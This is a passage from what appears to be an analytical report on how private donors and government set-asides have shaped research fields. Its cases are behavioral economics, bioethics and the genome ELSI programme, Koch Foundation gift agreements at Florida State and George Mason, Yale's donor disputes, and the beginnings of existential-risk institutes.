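The Russell Sage Foundation spent $8.3 million on behavioral economics between 1986 and about 2011, or roughly $330,000 a year, perhaps enough to pay two professors. Camerer, who was a founding member of the Roundtable and so not a neutral judge, called it the best investment in social science, dollar for dollar, that any foundation had ever made.

The main ideas of behavioral economics came before the foundation money. Thaler had found Kahneman and Tversky's work by 1976, and arranged to spend 1977–78 near them at Stanford. Prospect theory appeared in 1979, and in 1980 Thaler published the article that Kahneman considered the founding text of the field. In Germany, Reinhard Selten had read Simon and started running economic experiments in the 1950s, and his students later spread experimental methods across Europe. Sent argues that by the 1980s mainstream economists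 had also become more willing to consider psychology, because they had run into mathematical difficulties with their own theories.

Heukelom still rejects the idea that behavioral economics would have developed the same way without foundation money, because the usual funders would not support it in the 1980s. His argument is strongest for 1983 to about 1994, when the field had few members and powerful opponents. A year with Kahneman may have mattered a great deal to Thaler, as a summer school may have to a student whose professors thought the subject was a joke. Without the grants, economists would probably have accepted loss aversion and similar findings eventually, but more slowly, and perhaps under different leaders and with more influence from Simon.

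The foundations could achieve a lot with little money because others were already paying for nearly everything else. Universities employed the researchers, established journals published their work, and economics departments had jobs for their students. Cognitive science had cost Sloan more because no single discipline could cover the whole field, so Sloan paid for new centres.

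## Bioethics: from private centres to a fixed share of the genome budget

Bioethicists study moral questions in medicine and biology, such as who should get a scarce treatment and what researchers must tell the people they experiment on. Private donors paid for the field's first two American centres around 1970. Behavioral economists could take existing jobs in economics departments, but in 1970 medical schools and hospitals had little demand for ethicists. Government created much of the later demand, first through laws and commissions on medical research and then, from 1990, by setting aside a fixed share of the budget for mapping human genes.

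### Two centres and their donors

Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, and Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, founded the Hastings Center in 1969 on the second floor of Callahan's house in Hastings-on-Hudson, New York. Callahan recalled in an essay for the center on its 50th anniversary that neither man had ever run an organisation or raised money. John D. Rockefeller III and Elizabeth Dollard gave their own money, and the Rockefeller Foundation and a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, also contributed. The center hired researchers, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and started a journal, which soon became the field's most important. But no university supported it, and a former visitor recalls in Bioethics Today's *A Tribute to Daniel Callahan 1930-2019* that Callahan periodically warned the staff they would run out of money within months.

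The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971 with $1.35 million from the Kennedy family's foundation. Its first director, André Hellegers, was a Catholic obstetrician who wanted ethicists, doctors, scientists and demographers to work on the same problems. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. According to Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics*, it also built the world's first library of bioethics, compiled the field's first bibliography and encyclopedia, and from 1975 ran an annual course for health professionals. Despite backing from the university and the Kennedys, the institute needed a new director in the 1980s to stabilise its finances. The federal National Library of Medicine later gave it an $8 million contract for the library, according to Bioethics Today's *They Came Around...to Giving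 a Contract to Georgetown's Kennedy Institute*.

Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders of bioethics spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He suspects the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but he also thinks they were lucky, because the government started looking for ethicists just as the new centres had some to offer.

### Demand created by law

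In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years observing hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. This was the worst of several research scandals, and Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The act set up a National Commission to work out ethical rules for experiments on people. No more than five of its 11 members could be scientists who did such experiments.

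The commission also needed writers. Tom Beauchamp, an early recruit to the Kennedy Institute, was the main author of its Belmont Report, which based research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. He and James Childress, another of the institute's scholars, also wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which sets out a similar list of principles. As in area studies, a donor had funded the people the government turned to a few years later.

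The act also required ethics review boards. Under the U.S. Code's *General Provisions* (2013), any institution that applies for federal health money to do research on people must have a board to review that research. Hospitals set up a second kind of committee, which advises on the treatment of patients. In a survey published in 1983, only 4.3% of larger hospitals had one. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and two years later the figure was 60%, though the rise is so large that the surveys may have counted different things. From 1988, the body that accredits hospitals required them to have such a committee or an equivalent.

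Medical schools changed almost as quickly. None of the 94 schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 some 84% of schools did. The historian Robert Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser, explains that there had been no market for textbooks on the subject before then, so teachers used Beauchamp and Childress's book. Baker thinks American bioethicists gained authority because the American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience since 1903. Bioethicists remained less important in Britain and the Netherlands, where doctors' organisations had kept control of the subject.

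Legal requirements give a field an income that no donor controls, because each hospital or university has to meet them out of its own budget. If 85 medical schools had each paid one ethics teacher $50,000 a year in the 1980s (an invented but plausible salary), they would have spent $4.25 million a year in total, more than twice the founding donors' average annual giving. No single school could do the field much harm by closing its course. A foundation that disliked a salaried teacher's opinions had no grant to withhold, and the teacher could do research in the time left over from teaching.

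The income has limits, though. The law requires an institution to have a review board but not to hire a bioethicist for it, and many board members are doctors, scientists and administrators with other jobs. Institutions mainly want teaching, advice on difficult cases and help with consent forms. Research on larger questions still needed a funder.

### Watson's announcement and the 5% law

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to map and sequence all human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. Its planners had good reason to worry about how people might use the results. American states had used eugenics to justify forced sterilisation, and it had helped to inspire the Holocaust. In October 1988 James Watson, head of the project at the NIH, told a press conference that part of its budget would pay for research on its effects on society. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014), in *Adapt or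 perish*, describe the announcement as unexpected and say that it made the NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics.

The result was a programme on the ethical, legal and social implications of genome research, usually shortened to ELSI. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces how its share of the genome budget grew. The NIH genome centre, now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), began by giving ELSI grants 3% of its budget and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American sponsor, set nothing aside until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989, and then gave 3%.

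At first, officials had only promised these shares. In June 1993 Congress turned the NIH's share into a set-aside, a fixed part of a larger public budget reserved for one kind of research. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* states that the director must make available "not less than 5 percent" for proposals on the ethical and legal issues of the genome project, unless the director certifies to two committees of Congress that too few such proposals met the legal standards for review. The Department of Energy's share had no such protection, and the department eventually closed its programme. Its programme was also smaller and at one point had a single member of staff, so the law may not be the only reason the NIH's lasted longer.

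The wording covers "ethical and legal issues" but does not mention social ones, so a director could spend the full 5% without funding any sociology.

### One year's arithmetic

In the 2020 fiscal year NHGRI had $430 million for research outside its own laboratories and spent about $22 million of it, or 5.1%, on ELSI. About $15 million of the ELSI money (68%) went to projects proposed by researchers, and the other $7 million went to projects designed by the institute. If a large project costs $500,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), $15 million would support about 30 at a time. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of genome science but very large for philosophers and lawyers. The programme had $1.57 million in 1990, its first year.

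The amount required depends on which budget the 5% applies to. The law refers to the money Congress appropriates for NHGRI's general purposes, while the institute counts only its spending on outside research. Congress gave the institute $663.2 million for 2026 (Hutter, 2026, *Director's Update*), and 5% of that would be $33.2 million. If 70% of the budget went to outside researchers, the institute's method would require $23.2 million, about $10 million less for the year.

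A fixed share also ties the ethicists' income to what Congress spends on genomics. Their minimum rises and falls in proportion to that budget, so they get increases without having to ask for them.

### What the grants paid for

The first call for proposals, in 1989, contained five broad questions, such as what concerns the research raised for society. A revised call in 1990 listed nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, genetic counselling, reproductive decisions and the history of eugenics. By September 1991 the NIH had funded 25 grants and ten national conferences. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) breaks down the $23.5 million the institute set aside in 2023. Researchers' own projects received 60%, and another 11% paid for training that researchers had proposed. Most of the rest supported research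 centres, a national resource centre and a conference.

Panels of outside researchers score these proposals, as they do proposals for the NIH's laboratory grants, and an advisory council considers the results before the institute makes its awards. The process may favour some disciplines, because applicants for the largest standard grants must present preliminary data. A social scientist can collect such data in a small survey, but a philosopher or theologian may never have any. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic analyses among the funded projects, and suggested that this type of grant might be the reason.

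The working group that steered the programme also spoke independently at first. The two agencies had set it up with lawyers, ethicists, geneticists and others, and it ran task forces on insurance and privacy and made policy recommendations. In early 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said it needed some limits because it was not "a free-standing commission".

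Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an evaluation, which concluded that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body. The remaining members resigned, and the agencies replaced the group with a committee that mainly reviewed grants and planned research. Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to get rid of a group he could not control, or that the evaluation may just have moved the group's policy work to other federal committees. The timing favours the first explanation, though most of those other committees did exist.

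### Questions the science can live with

The main charge against the programme is that ethicists paid from the budget of the science they examine will avoid questions that threaten it. Bioethicists raised this concern at the start. Some feared that the money would make them beholden to the genome project, or would lead them to study the uses of its results instead of the project itself. They might then study how to obtain consent for a genetic test, for example, but never ask whether the country should spend so much on genetics. AI companies that pay into public grants for alignment research invite a similar suspicion.

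Watson gave them some encouragement when he later said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes the remark from a 1996 commentary in the journal Science. Andrews reported that he also said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Her account is second-hand, she had left in anger, and Watson liked to provoke. Even if he meant it, he did not choose each grant, so his motives are poor evidence about what the researchers went on to write.

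In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans studied how Americans' public debate about human genetic engineering changed between the late 1950s and the mid-1990s. He used citations in publications on the subject to identify the most influential authors in each period and the groups they formed, then read the influential texts to see how they argued. Early on, theologians and scientists debated ends, such as whether humans should direct their own evolution at all. By the 1990s bioethicists dominated the debate, and they mostly took a few ends for granted, such as relieving suffering and respecting choice, and asked whether a technique served those ends safely. Evans calls this a shift from a "thick" debate to a "thin" one.

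Evans traces the shift largely to government advisory commissions. Officials who must justify decisions to a whole country prefer arguments based on a short list of values that everyone supposedly shares, and bioethicists could supply such a list. Most of the shift happened before the first ELSI grants in 1990, so his evidence implicates the National Commission and its successors more than the genome budget. It also complicates the case for demand created by law, which freed bioethicists from their donors but gave them a new client with preferences of its own.

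Supporters of the shared principles can reply that a public body in a country of many religions should not base its advice on one of them. Technology may also explain part of the change. In the 1960s nobody could alter a patient's genes, so people discussed the future of the species. By 1990 doctors were starting trials of gene therapy, and whether a trial would kill its patients had become an urgent question. Citation counts also favour professional writing, and believers may have kept arguing about ends in churches and magazines, where few academics would cite them. Still, Evans makes a good case that the principles both helped officials and narrowed the debate.

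Comparing the projects that NHGRI funded with those it turned down would test the charge more directly. Dolan and colleagues suggest a similar test, a new review of the grants to see how many serve the institute's aims and whether work critical of genome science is missing. They point out that the institute wants patients and doctors to adopt genomic medicine and needs thousands of volunteers for its studies, so research with no practical use may have a low priority. Dolan works at the programme's national resource centre, which NHGRI funds. The fact that she published this suggests that grantees can criticise the funder, but it is weaker evidence about applicants who never received a grant.

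Greenbaum's *Grand challenge* (2013) reports that some critics have the opposite complaint. They fear that a permanent body of academic ethicists will always find something to oppose, however little it knows about industry. Others have warned that speculation about distant harms can mislead the public and turn it against promising research.

### The defence

Defenders point to changes in law and policy. An ELSI task force sent recommendations on genetic information and insurance to the Clinton administration's health reformers, who included them in their 1993 bill. The bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped insurers from treating a genetic risk as an existing illness in people who were not yet ill. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 barred health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. NHGRI says only that ELSI research "contributed momentum"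 to the act, which seems about right for a bill with many supporters. ELSI findings also informed a federal committee's report that became part of the evidence in a lawsuit over gene patents. The Supreme Court ruled in that case in 2013 that nobody may patent naturally occurring genes.

These results show that the group got something done, contrary to what Watson allegedly hoped. They are weaker evidence of its independence, because genome scientists had little to lose from either outcome. People are more willing to give DNA to a study when they don't fear for their jobs or insurance, and gene patents can obstruct research. ELSI research that led the institute to drop or delay a project it wanted would be stronger evidence. With the programme's support, the lawyer George Annas drafted a genetic privacy act that might have constrained researchers more, but Congress never passed it.

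The programme's best defence may be the literature it created. Dolan and colleagues say almost nothing had been written on the social effects of a new technology before the programme began. It has since trained several generations of researchers, and other governments have copied it. In 2001, for instance, the Netherlands reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics budget for similar work.

### Housing the money elsewhere

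Several people have proposed moving the work out of the genome institute. In 1992 a House committee recommended an advisory commission on the genome project, funded with part of the ELSI grant money. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly replaced Andrews in 1996, wanted the working group to be independent of the genome centre and asked why ethics should get only 5%: "What about 50:50?" The evaluators that year suggested a committee on genetics policy in the office of the health secretary, who oversees the NIH. Dolan and colleagues also want agencies outside the NIH to make national science policy, but they would keep the research programme where it is and have it help scholars reach policymakers.

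A separate commission could question the genome project itself without offending its funder, but politicians can let it lapse. The health secretary set up a committee on genetic testing in 1998, but its successor closed in 2011. Two presidential bodies on bioethics lasted five and eight years. The 5% set-aside has outlived them all, partly because it sits inside a science budget that Congress wants to protect. A law moving the same sum to another agency might give ethicists both independence and lasting funding, but they would lose their automatic share of any growth in the genomics budget and much of their daily contact with the scientists.

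### The set-aside in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has not repealed the set-aside, but it has changed much around it. In March 2025 the NIH did not renew the term of NHGRI's director, Eric Green, who had held the post for more than 15 years, and two weeks later it put his successor on leave (Fierce Biotech's *New leader of NIH's genome research institute put on administrative leave*). The institute also lost its History of Genomics Program, which had dealt with some of the genome project's less creditable episodes, such as misleading volunteers who donated DNA in Buffalo (Contingent Magazine's *The Losses*). In May 2026 the institute still had only an acting director, Carolyn Hutter.

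The money has held up better than the leadership. The president asked for $27.9 billion for the NIH in 2026, and Congress gave it $47.5 billion. For 2027 he proposed $620 million for NHGRI, a cut of 6.5%, which would lower the ELSI minimum by about the same proportion. But Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, reports deeper disruption than the NIH's steady total suggests. Ginexi (2026), in *Written Testimony* to a House committee, reports that the agency had terminated or suspended at least 5,468 grants by April 2026, and that work on health disparities was among the subjects hit hardest. That subject is close to the work of ethicists who study unequal access to genetic medicine.

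NIH review panels now discuss only the top third of applications, but the institutes may also fund applications from a middle third that the panels have marked as competitive without discussing them. This gives officials more discretion in choosing among proposals that no panel has discussed.

The programme has also changed how it describes the research it wants. In March 2025, NHGRI's *Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program* expressed particular interest in communities that biomedical research had underserved or mistreated. The plan to renew the grants, NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026), encourages involving communities "where appropriate" and asks for replicable methods that yield "objective findings". One of the four research areas changed from "sociocultural structures and values" to "norms, values, and beliefs". The institute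 says the changes are minor and simplify the language, and they may have little effect on which projects are funded. But applicants read such documents closely, and a law that guarantees the amount of funding does not prevent officials from changing the research questions.

Bioethicists have meanwhile gone back to private donors. In 2025 the Greenwall Foundation, which supports bioethics, created emergency grants for its current and former scholars who had been hurt by the federal changes. It also gave Sandra Lee of Columbia University, one of Dolan's co-authors, $284,647 over two years to map the areas of bioethics that the government has stopped funding or made a lower priority (Greenwall Foundation's *The Future of Bioethics*). Per year, that grant equals about 0.6% of the 2023 ELSI set-aside.

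## Endowed chairs and gift agreements: the Koch grants and other disputed gifts

The 5% set-aside guarantees money for research on genetics and ethics, but it creates no permanent posts. Universities create those, often with a donor's help. How much control the donor keeps depends on the form of the gift and on the gift agreement, a contract that sets out the gift, its purpose and the donor's rights. Some of the best-documented disputes over such agreements concern the Charles Koch Foundation. Charles Koch, a billionaire industrialist and libertarian, has used it to support free-market economics at two public universities, Florida State and George Mason in Virginia.

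### What $5 million buys

At a payout of 4.5%, a chair endowed with $5 million receives $225,000 a year, which might cover the salary, benefits and expenses of one senior professor. If the investments earn 7% in a year, the fund has $5.125 million left after the payout, 2.5% more than it started with. That growth keeps up with inflation of 2.5%, but academic pay can rise faster than prices. If the cost of the post rose by 3.5% a year, the payout would cover only about 75% of it after 30 years, and the university would have to fund the rest.

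Some gifts don't cover the full cost of a chair even at the start. In 1990 two Koch family foundations gave $250,000 each for a chair in international economics at George Mason. At 4.5%, their $500,000 would have yielded $22,500 a year, far less than an eminent scholar earns. The George Mason University Foundation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1990) required the university to supply the rest "on a continuing basis". The donors also jointly chose one of the five members of the committee that would nominate any later holder, so they kept some influence over appointments to a post that the university mostly paid for.

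A donor can instead give an expendable grant, which the university spends completely. A grant of $5 million spread over five years would pay for four professors at $225,000 a year each, with $100,000 a year left over. The money would be gone by the sixth year, so a careful university would hire the professors on fixed-term contracts.

A donor can also start a tenure line by paying for its first years. In the *George Mason University Foundation Gift Agreement* (2018), the Charles Koch Foundation promised up to $5 million for three posts in economics. The department had asked for $8 million for five posts, at $1.5 million for each junior professor over six years and $2 million for a senior one. After six years, the university would pay each professor for as long as they stayed. If a junior professor stays for 30 years at $225,000 a year, the university will pay $5.4 million over the last 24.

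| Use of $5 million | Posts at $225,000 a year | When the donor stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Endowed chair | 1 | The return on the capital still pays for the post |
| Five-year grant | 4 | The posts end |
| First six years of tenure lines | 3 | The university pays for the posts |

The endowed chair and the tenure lines outlast the donor because the university owns the capital or has promised the salaries. But the donor of a chair fixes its subject for as long as the chair exists, even if the subject goes out of date. A donor who starts tenure lines influences how the university will spend its own money, since a future dean must pay those three economists before hiring a historian. In 2016, for example, the Koch Foundation and an anonymous donor gave George Mason's law school $30 million and required the university to fund 12 new faculty posts for at least ten years. At $225,000 a year each,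 those posts would cost $27 million over ten years, almost as much as the gift. The page of the *Faculty Senate Ad Hoc Committee on Donor Influence Policy* lists a later motion by the faculty senate to pause gifts that fund permanent posts only temporarily.

### Florida State, 2008 to 2014

The Koch Foundation approached Florida State in 2007, when the university was short of money. In the agreement they signed the next year, the foundation pledged $1.5 million towards a six-year budget of $6.59 million, according to Times Higher Education's *A gift too far*. The money was for a programme on political economy and free enterprise with five professorships.

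The foundation's power came mostly from choosing the three members of an advisory board. *A Student Review of FSU Gift Acceptance Policy* (2015), a report by FSU Progress Coalition and UnKoch My Campus, which campaigned against the grant, quotes a clause under which no money for any post would be "released without the review and approval" of the board. The board also judged whether the programme served the foundation's "objectives and purposes", which were to advance ideas such as private property and individual freedom. If the foundation was dissatisfied, it could withdraw after giving the university 15 days to fix the problem.

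The foundation also wanted Bruce Benson to stay on as chair of the economics department. Benson wrote in a 2007 memo that the foundation would not commit the proposed sum unless he did, and he received a $105,000 bonus for staying. He later said the documents from that year reflected the "early stages of discussion" (Center for Public Integrity's *Koch Foundation proposal to college*). But a faculty committee found that the final agreement also made money depend on his staying and getting a raise.

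The deal attracted little notice until 2011, when Kent Miller, a retired psychology professor, and Ray Bellamy, a surgeon, heard talk of outside influence and read the documents. Neither knew anyone in the economics department. They describe what followed in *Fine Print, Restrictive Grants, and Academic Freedom*, an article for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Their opinion piece in the local paper led to a longer report in the St. Petersburg Times, and the story spread across the country. The university's president, Eric Barron, then asked the faculty senate to investigate.

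Accounts differ about how the foundation used its power. Hundley (2011) reported in *Billionaire's role in hiring decisions at Florida State University raises questions* that the foundation rejected nearly 60% of the faculty's suggestions before agreeing on two people. Barron said that neither of the two had been on the Koch representative's list (Flanigan (2011), in *FSU changes rules on corporate donors after Koch scandal*). Both statements can be true, because a donor with a veto can block candidates without getting its own preferred candidates hired. The foundation later claimed in *An open letter to our current and future university partners* (Charles Koch Foundation, 2018) that it never exercised its option to review candidates, which is much harder to believe.

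The senate's committee publicly concluded that the department had managed the appointments properly, but that several clauses could allow undue influence. A harsher early draft by one of the committee's leaders became public years later, when students obtained it through records requests. According to the draft, the dean had refused to let the economists vote on the agreement, and those who objected felt intimidated. Its first recommendation was to consider ending the agreement. But it also reported that the economists unanimously thought the two new professors outstanding, and that nobody had limited what the two could research or teach.

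Undergraduate teaching was a bigger problem than the two professors' research. Miller and Bellamy thought the newspapers had paid too much attention to hiring, because instructors linked to the programme taught introductory courses to about 7,000 students a year. The bank BB&T's foundation had also given $3 million on condition that the university create a course with Ayn Rand, the novelist and champion of capitalism, as required reading. Every undergraduate in the business college was to receive a copy of her novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

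In 2013 the university and the Koch Foundation rewrote their agreement, whose text appears in Academe Blog's *An MOU Relating to a Grant from the Koch Foundation* (2015). Under the new procedure, the economists nominated a candidate, the dean approved the choice, and the department made an offer. The university asked the foundation for money only after that, and the offer stood even if the foundation refused. The advisory board now had two economists and one Koch representative. The university's gift rules of that year warned against letting a donor control more than 49% of a committee's votes, and the Koch representative had only a third. But the board's decisions had to be unanimous, so the representative could still block any of them.

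This agreement became public about a year after it was signed. In KUNC's *Koch Foundation Criticized Again For Influencing Florida State* (2014), a student critic said the agreement gave the Kochs at least as much power over hiring as before. Faculty senate leaders disagreed, and Florida State University quoted them in its defence. Mark Isaac, the new chair of economics, added that stopping his colleagues from applying to a foundation that others disliked would itself violate their academic freedom.

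The student underrated the new hiring procedure. A dean who must make the offer first has to be ready to pay for it, so the donor has much less power to veto a hire. A poor university may still prefer candidates the donor is likely to fund. The defenders also had no good answer to another clause, which required holders of the professorships to "agree to support" the foundation's objectives. An economist who came to doubt those objectives would have broken the terms of the post.

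### George Mason and the filing cabinet

George Mason was much more important to Koch. Letiecq, in *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*, puts the contributions from Koch and his foundation between 2005 and 2015 at nearly $100 million. Letiecq, a professor there, led the local AAUP chapter during the campaign to see the agreements. Gifts to the university go through the George Mason University Foundation, a private nonprofit that did not have to answer records requests. Transparent GMU, a student group, sued the foundation and the university. The case revealed that the university had kept some of the agreements in one of its own filing cabinets, and in April 2018 the university released ten agreements.

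The agreements, from 2003 to 2011, paid for professors at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank on campus. A five-member committee chose each professor, and the donors could name two of its members, according to CBS News. The donors' appointees could also sit on an advisory board, which could recommend that Mercatus dismiss a professor who failed to meet its standards (The Christian Science Monitor's *George Mason faculty wants disclosure of Koch agreements*).

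According to many headlines, Koch had a say in hiring and firing. Hardin (2018), in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants*, denied this on the Koch Foundation's behalf. His denial is reasonable on firing, because the board could recommend removing someone from the think tank but not from the university. It is weaker on hiring, because people who help choose the candidates have a say, even though two members of five cannot outvote the others and all but the earliest agreement left the final decision to the university's procedures.

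The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, wrote to staff that the agreements "fall short of the standards of academic independence I expect". Only one agreement was still in force, and its donor agreed to cancel it and let the university spend the remaining $67,935 as it liked. Cabrera also ordered a review of 314 agreements that supported faculty posts. The reviewers found 44 potential violations in 29 of the agreements (about 9%), which suggests that most donors had not asked for improper rights. The campaign group UnKoch My Campus complained in *A Closer Look at GMU’s Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) that the review had ignored centres such as Mercatus.

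Cabrera had also written that he had made academic independence a priority in all gift agreements since he arrived in 2012. The law school's agreement with its anonymous donor, signed in 2016, makes this hard to accept. According to UnKoch My Campus' *Donor Influence at George Mason Finally Exposed*, the donor promised $4 million a year for five years. A separate fund could end the agreement if it decided, in its "sole and absolute discretion", that the school no longer focused on an agreed mission. The fund's president was Leonard Leo of the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group. The university also had to notify the donor immediately if the dean changed.

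By then the Koch Foundation had dropped the worst clauses from its own agreements. The one it signed with George Mason in March 2018, seven weeks before the old ones became public, left the selection and evaluation of professors to the university's "sole discretion". The foundation could terminate the agreement only if the university broke its terms or misused the money, or if the law required it. But the university had to request each year's payment, and the foundation could refuse without giving a reason, so it could stop paying for the professors before the six years were up.

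The foundation also began to publish its multi-year agreements with universities. The students lost their case in December 2019, when Virginia's Supreme Court ruled that the university's foundation was not a public body and could keep its records private (The Conversation's *Why some public universities get to keep their donors secret*). By then George Mason had changed its policy and was accepting the conditions of new gifts in writing, which put those conditions on the public record.

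### Yale refuses one donor and gives way to others

Yale, a private and much richer university, once returned a large gift. Lee Bass, a Texas billionaire and Yale graduate, donated $20 million in 1991 for the study of Western civilization. The gift was to endow seven senior and four junior posts, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Family Gives Yale U. $20 Million for the Study of Western Civilization*. At 4.5%, $20 million yields $900,000 a year, or about $82,000 per post if Yale spent it all on these posts.

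More than three years later, Yale had still not designed the course Bass wanted (The Christian Science Monitor's *At Yale, Delay on Proposed Western Civilization Course Stirs Controversy*). A student journal accused the university of misleading him. Judith Rodin, the former provost, replied that she had turned down four new assistant professorships for purely financial reasons. Bass then asked for the right to approve appointments. Yale's president, Richard Levin, said the university was ready to run the original programme but could not accept the new condition, and in March 1995 Yale agreed to return the money (The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Yale agrees to return $20 million* (1995)).

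Time's *How to Lose $20 Million* blamed incompetent management and gave Yale little credit for principle. Yale was right to refuse Bass more control, but it had also given him a good reason to want it. That autumn Levin expanded an existing first-year programme on Western literature, so Yale seems to have ended up paying for part of what Bass had wanted. Gifts with conditions were already common by then. They had more than doubled since 1975, according to Times Higher Education's *Yale gift continues trend to restricted donations* (1995). In that article, a leading fundraiser called only Bass's request for his money back "aberrant".

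The second dispute involved a long-ignored clause in a gift agreement with Yale. In 2006 Nicholas Brady, a former US Treasury secretary, and Charles Johnson, a businessman, gave the university $17.5 million to endow its Grand Strategy programme, a year-long course in statecraft for about 20 students. The agreement called for a five-person "board of visitors" to advise on appointments, but Yale never set one up. Beverly Gage, a historian, became director in 2017 and added domestic policy and grassroots social movements to the course. According to Duke Law's *Beverly Gage, Yale University*, she met no interference until another teacher on the programme published an article about protecting America from "the next Donald Trump".

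Brady complained that this was not what he and Johnson had signed up for, and eventually invoked the old clause. Yale then accepted Johnson's list of names for the board, which included Henry Kissinger (Yale Alumni Magazine's *Light & Verity*). Gage resigned in March 2021, but the public didn't learn of it until September (Yale Daily News' *Beverly Gage resigns as Grand Strategy director over academic freedom concerns* (2022)). Yale set up a committee to review its gift policy and recommend how professors could raise concerns about gifts (Insight Into Academia's *Yale Committee to Investigate Donor Influences on Academic Freedom*).

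Yale already held the capital, so it did not need Brady and Johnson's approval to keep the programme running. But universities hope that donors will give again. Barron had said that "a happy donor is a future opportunity for the university" when he defended involving donors in searches at Florida State.

### Safeguards

The AAUP's 1940 statement of principles entitles university teachers to full freedom in research and in publishing the results, as long as they perform their other duties adequately. Miller and Bellamy, who were writing for themselves, proposed a simple limit on donors. A donor may specify the general area of a gift and ask how the university spent the money, "but nothing beyond that". The disputes at the three universities suggest how to put these principles into a contract:

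- The donor takes no part in hiring. This also rules out approving job advertisements, deciding whether to pay for a particular candidate, and making the money depend on who runs the department.
- The university publishes the whole agreement before signing it, including any side letters. BB&T's agreement with Florida State was two pages long, and nearly all the conditions were in an attached letter.
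- Elected faculty representatives review the agreement before anyone signs it. They also reread old ones, since a forgotten clause can come back as it did at Yale.
- The donor can stop paying if the university misuses the money, but not because of what somebody teaches or concludes. Payments follow a fixed schedule and need no yearly approval.
- Researchers can publish their results, including criticism of the donor, without asking permission.

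George Mason University's *Gift Acceptance Policy*, last revised in January 2025, bars gifts that influence the selection of faculty, presume "a particular result or conclusion of scholarly work" or give a donor influence over whether someone keeps a job. A committee reviews conditional gifts of $250,000 or more, unless they support established programmes. It also reviews gifts that endow a post with less than the university's minimum, a rule that would have applied to the 1990 Koch chair.

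However, the policy depends heavily on administrators. Only three of the committee's ten members are elected faculty representatives. The fundraising office decides which gifts the committee sees, and the president makes the final decision and can approve exceptions. At Florida State in 2015, one man headed both the university's fundraising office and the foundation that received the gifts, and he alone could grant exceptions to the gift rules. George Mason's policy also excludes grants, which have their own rules. This is a serious gap for any research centre funded mainly by short grants, as many existential-risk institutes have been.

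### What a good contract cannot prevent

Donors have a right to choose what they pay for, and even their critics mostly accept this. David Rasmussen, the dean who signed the Koch agreement at Florida State, said that the two new professors let him offer eight more courses a year and that refusing the money would have been "irresponsible". The holder of a chair in the economics of property rights has to study that subject but is free to reach any conclusion about it. The objectives at Florida State went further. They assumed that free markets and private property promote prosperity, and the professors were asked to support that view. It would be just as wrong to require the holder of a chair in labour economics to support trade unions.

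Scholars also choose their donors. Six of the 30 economists in Benson's department, himself included, already favoured free markets, and he told Hundley that he agreed with the Kochs "whether they give us money or not". The Koch Foundation says it gave up its say over candidates because universities attracted such good ones without its help. If so, it lost little. Even under an agreement that includes every safeguard on the list, a donor can pick a department whose members share its views and let them hire people like themselves.

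Tan describes foundations that steer scholars without instructing them. They hire programme officers who have doctorates in the fields they fund and seem like colleagues to scholars, hold training sessions for new deans, and sometimes coach applicants on what to write. None of this would appear in a gift agreement. Tan describes these methods but does not measure their effects, so his essay is better evidence that such influence is possible than that it changes what scholars conclude.

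Graduate students on a Koch-funded fellowship at Florida State learned that if their interests changed, the department would move them to an ordinary teaching assistantship, according to a 2014 university committee report that the campaigners quote. The campaigners say this meant a large pay cut and twice the departmental work. A donor may reasonably fund only one subject, and the students were free to study others, but those who lost interest in the funded subject had a strong financial reason to keep quiet about it.

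## Existential-risk institutes inside universities: Oxford, Cambridge and others

Donors have paid for much of the university research on existential risk, usually with grants lasting a few years. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in 2005 and closed in April 2024, with much of its largest grant unspent. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, opened in 2018 and closed in July 2025. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded in 2012, is still open and has started a master's degree, but it has hired the degree's teachers on temporary contracts.

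### FHI's donors

In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had met Martin, persuaded the university to spend a small part of the money on an institute for "big-picture questions", as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). The institute's first grant paid for a few people to work there for three years.

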